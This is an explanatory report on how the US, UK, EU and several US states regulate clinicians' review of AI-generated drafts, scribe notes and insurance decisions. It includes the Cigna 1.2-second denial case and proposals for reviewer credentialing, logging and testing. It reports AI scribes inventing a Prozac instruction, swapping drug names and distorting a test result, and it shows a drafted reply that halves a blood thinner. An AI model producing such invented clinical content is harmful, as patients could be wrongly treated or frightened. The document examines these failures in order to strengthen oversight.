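In the United States, decision-support software may not need the Food and Drug Administration's approval if a clinician can review its recommendations. A 2016 law exempts this software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work from medical information, and it must advise a health professional, not a patient. The professional must also be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

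The agency revised its guidance on this test in January 2026. Under the previous version, software that gave only one recommendation generally counted as a device. The agency now intends not to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the product meets the other conditions. Software for urgent decisions can still fail the test, because the clinician may not have time to examine the basis for its recommendation.

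The change makes sense for simple cases, where listing unsuitable alternatives would waste time. But someone who sees a single answer has nothing to compare it with, and showing the basis for that answer doesn't always prevent mistakes. When physicians used the dermatology system CORA, a citation that seemed to support a wrong answer made them much more likely to abandon a right one.

The test also concerns what a clinician could do with the product, so the software's legal status doesn't depend on whether a hospital's doctors actually open the sources.

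Britain treats AI scribes similarly. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) clarified in summer 2026 that tools intended solely to transcribe, summarize or draft letters for a clinician to review are not medical devices. It advised users to consider carefully what they need for safe use. In both countries, a product can avoid testing by the regulator partly because a clinician is supposed to check its output, but the exemption does not depend on how well clinicians do so.

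### Errors that patients noticed

Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, gave examples in August 2026 of what can go wrong. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes four of them.

| What happened | Type of error |
|---|---|
| A result of "null demyelination" became demyelination, a form of nerve damage seen in multiple sclerosis | Wrong detail |
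| The scribe replaced a drug with one that had a similar name | Wrong detail |
| A summary left out the instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine | Omission |
| A note recorded advice to continue Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed | Invention |

Patients were often the ones who noticed such errors. The watchdog warned that mistakes may stay in the record if the patient doesn't catch them. These individual cases can't show how often scribes make mistakes or how many mistakes clinicians corrected first. But each error must have gotten past whatever review took place, and a patient who had trusted the demyelination result could have spent months fearing a disease they didn't have.

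The clinician is formally responsible for checking the note. In Healthcare Today's *Logging the hazard* (2026), the GP Tim Cooper calls clinician review a critical safety control but says almost nobody has been trained to do it. Cooper works for Heidi, which sells AI scribes, and he acknowledges the conflict of interest, but his claim about training still seems plausible. Around 40% of British GPs now use a scribe, and the health service in England uses 27 different ones, which may well make different mistakes.

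### The clinical safety officer

In England, two NHS safety standards require both the manufacturer of a health IT system and the organisation that deploys it to appoint a clinical safety officer, whose job already includes managing the risk from AI-generated clinical content. The officer is a registered clinician trained in risk management who oversees a list of hazards and the controls for each, and approves the written argument that the system is safe enough to use.

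The safety officer approves the system and its controls, not each note. For an AI scribe, the hazard might be "wrong drug in the record" and the control might be "clinician checks the draft". The officer can accept that control as written or ask how many wrong drugs clinicians caught in a test. If they caught 30%, the other 70% would stay in the record, and the hospital needs another control, such as software that compares each drug with the patient's medicine list.

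### What the National Commission recommended

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent body set up by the MHRA, published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026 after gathering evidence from more than 12,000 people. According to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), public support for medical AI came with conditions, including meaningful human oversight and openness about when AI is in use.

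The Commission proposed staged authorisation, in which a new model works under close supervision before it gets fuller approval. It also wanted continuous monitoring of AI devices after approval. Utah's renewal pilot follows a similar sequence, but the company's own physicians do the reviewing.

According to HTN's summary, the proposals most relevant to reviewers would have manufacturers, hospitals, professionals and regulators share responsibility for risk. Contracts between manufacturers and hospitals would specify the controls each must provide, partly so that frontline staff do not bear the whole burden. The Commission also questioned the system under which many manufacturers declare their own products to be Class I, the class of the discharge tool at Chelsea and Westminster Hospital.

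The government accepted all 44 of the AI Commission's recommendations on 6 October, but this has not yet changed a reviewer's legal duties. Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) reports that a full timetable is due by spring 2027 and that consultation on how to classify AI devices will begin next year.

### Blaming the person who signed

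Critics of these laws worry that a human reviewer can become a "liability sink" who takes the blame for a system they could not control. Medical Protection, which defends doctors in legal disputes, welcomed the Commission's recognition of this risk. It agreed that professionals should not be held responsible for risks they cannot realistically manage, but was disappointed that the Commission made no specific recommendation to update product liability law.

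According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues that oversight relies too heavily on individual clinicians reviewing each recommendation, and urges policymakers to reduce clinicians' role in oversight.

Price's argument is convincing for faults in the tool itself. A GP can't tell from one note that a scribe mishears a certain accent or has got worse since an update, so the manufacturer and the hospital have to test for that. The argument is weaker for facts about one patient. If the doctor and patient agreed to stop a drug and the note says to continue it, the doctor may be the only professional who can catch the error. It would therefore be fair to hold the doctor liable for errors that a careful check could have caught, and the manufacturer or hospital liable for the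 rest.

### From licence to permission

These laws leave the authorisation of reviewers mostly to the hospital. Hospitals already do something similar for surgery. A licence allows a doctor to operate, but the hospital decides which operations that doctor may perform there. The table applies the same idea to AI drafts.

| Requirement | What the hospital establishes | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
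| Licence | The person's registration is current | A reviewer's licence has lapsed |
| Scope of practice | The law lets this profession make this decision | A nurse without prescribing rights approves a new dose |
| Local credentialing | The hospital has approved this person for this kind of output | A skin specialist approves advice on a child's insulin |
| Training for the tool | The person knows its common errors and can find planted ones | A doctor trained on last year's version reviews this year's |
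| Power to reject | An objection stops the output | A manager releases a draft that the reviewer refused |
| Withdrawal | Someone can suspend the permission, and does | A reviewer fails two tests and carries on |

The law settles the first two requirements in most places. Utah, for example, had to waive state rules to let an AI renew prescriptions. The software can enforce the third requirement by disabling the approve button for anyone not on the list for that kind of output.

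Reviewer training should end with a test, like the one for people who read cervical smears, because a certificate of attendance is weak evidence of how many errors someone catches. Senior doctors should take the test too, since experience only partly protected radiologists from being misled by wrong AI suggestions.

A reviewer's power to reject drafts depends partly on staffing. If a reviewer has an hour to clear 60 drafts, and holding one takes ten minutes of phone calls, 50 minutes remain for the other 59. Reviewers in that position may have full formal authority but rarely use it. The hospital could pass held drafts to a colleague or allow extra time for each one.

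Withdrawal of a reviewer's permission should apply only to the type of document they reviewed poorly. A pharmacist who misses too many errors in AI discharge documents can keep dispensing medicines, but should not approve those documents alone until they pass a new test. Permission should also lapse when the tool changes enough to make new kinds of mistakes. The hospital needs spare reviewers to make this practical. If it has five and suspends one, the other four each have 25% more to read, which could make them less careful.

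### A nurse, a pharmacist and a physician

A patient who takes apixaban, a blood thinner, to prevent a stroke might write, "I missed my tablet this morning. Should I take two tonight? I've had a few nosebleeds this week, and I'm taking ibuprofen for my back."

The AI drafts this reply: "Take only your usual dose tonight. Stop the ibuprofen, because it can make bleeding more likely. Halve your apixaban until the nosebleeds stop."

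The first two sentences are sensible, but the third is dangerous because a lower dose may not protect the patient from a stroke. Lowering the dose is also a change of treatment. The rules on who may approve each part vary by place, but a typical arrangement looks like this.

| Part of the draft | Registered nurse | Pharmacist | Physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take only the usual dose tonight | May approve under a written protocol | May approve | May approve |
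| Stop the ibuprofen | May approve if the protocol covers it | May approve | May approve |
| Halve the apixaban | May not approve | May approve only with authority to change doses | May approve, but should reject it |

The patient receives the whole message, so its riskiest sentence determines who may release it. Here, that is the physician or a pharmacist with authority to change doses. A gate that sorted drafts only by topic ("missed dose") could wrongly send this one to the nurse.

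Legal authority does not make the physician the best at finding errors. A pharmacist may be the most likely to question the halved dose. A nurse who often advises patients by phone may be the first to notice that the draft lacks a question about how heavy the nosebleeds are and advice on when to seek urgent help. The physician may know why this patient takes apixaban, or may be covering for a colleague and know nothing about the patient. The hospital could test who finds errors best by giving all three the same drafts with planted errors.

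It could also let more people stop a message than send one. The nurse in this example can't approve the draft, but should be able to hold it and pass it to the pharmacist. Approving a draft by mistake could cause a stroke, which is worse than the delay from holding one unnecessarily.

These differences do not matter under California's disclosure law. All three hold licences under the healing arts code, so the message would not need an AI label if any of them reviewed it. The Texas law does refer to scope of practice, and the nurse could not use AI to exceed it. Where Article 26 of the EU AI Act applied, the hospital would have to show why it considered its chosen reviewer competent.

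### Denials signed in 1.2 seconds

The best-known case of a signature without a real review comes from health insurance. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that software at Cigna, a large American insurer, compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna would pay for. Claims that didn't match went to company doctors, who could sign the denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

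Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total, compared with the 25,000 hours they would have needed to spend five minutes on each claim.

Cigna replied that the software, which was not generative AI, was simple sorting technology that helped to pay doctors faster for common, inexpensive procedures. The company also said that the review took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. That is fair, but a patient can still receive the bill if the insurer refuses to pay.

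Patients in California sued Cigna in July 2023. In March 2025, a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

The doctors in the report were authorised reviewers because they had licences and the company's permission to sign. But according to the report, they had neither the time nor the information to find a wrong denial. An adult reads about four words a second, or about five words in 1.2 seconds. Even a typical 55-word reply from the Dartmouth clinicians takes about 14 seconds to read once, without looking at the chart.

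### A law that names what the reviewer must consider

California's SB 1120 took effect on 1 January 2025, the same day as the state's disclosure law, but is much more specific about review. It covers health insurers that use AI, an algorithm or other software to decide, including after treatment, whether care is medically necessary. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, not the software alone, may deny, delay or change care on that ground. The reviewer must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

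The law covers any software tool, so it applies even if an insurer's system isn't AI. State regulators can inspect the tools. But many large employers pay for their staff's care themselves through plans governed by federal law, and the state generally can't regulate those plans.

Most of the other laws concern clinical care, so they would not apply to Cigna's denials. The table therefore shows what would happen if a hospital reviewer approved AI drafts at the same speed, except in the row for SB 1120, which covers an insurer's reviewer.

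| Law or test | Would 1.2 seconds per case break it? | How would anyone find out? |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 3030 | Yes, if the message went out unlabelled and nobody had read it | Probably through a complaint, as the law requires no record of the review |
| Texas SB 1188 | Probably, depending on the medical board's standards | An investigation after a credible allegation |
| Illinois therapy law | Probably, though the law doesn't define a review | An investigation by the state licensing department |
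| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Perhaps, if the hospital gave reviewers too little support | From system logs, if they happen to record review times |
| US test for decision-support software | No, because it concerns the product's design | The test does not look at how clinicians use the product |
| California SB 1120 | Yes, because nobody can consider a medical history in that time | An inspection by the state, if it asks for the review times |

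Under most of these laws, the signature would in practice be accepted until somebody complained. Patients can rarely complain, because they see only the final message and don't know how long anyone spent reviewing it. The 1.2-second figure became public only because Cigna had kept the data and journalists obtained it.

The law could make batch approvals much easier to detect by requiring hospitals to record when a reviewer opened each draft, which parts of the chart they looked at and when they approved it, and to show this log to inspectors. The log would cost little because records software already tracks much of this activity, as the study of inboxes at NYU Langone showed.

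Reviewers could get around a minimum time by leaving a draft open while they did something else. Inspectors could therefore use a log to find the fastest signatures but not slow, inattentive reviews, so they would also need the results of tests with planted errors.
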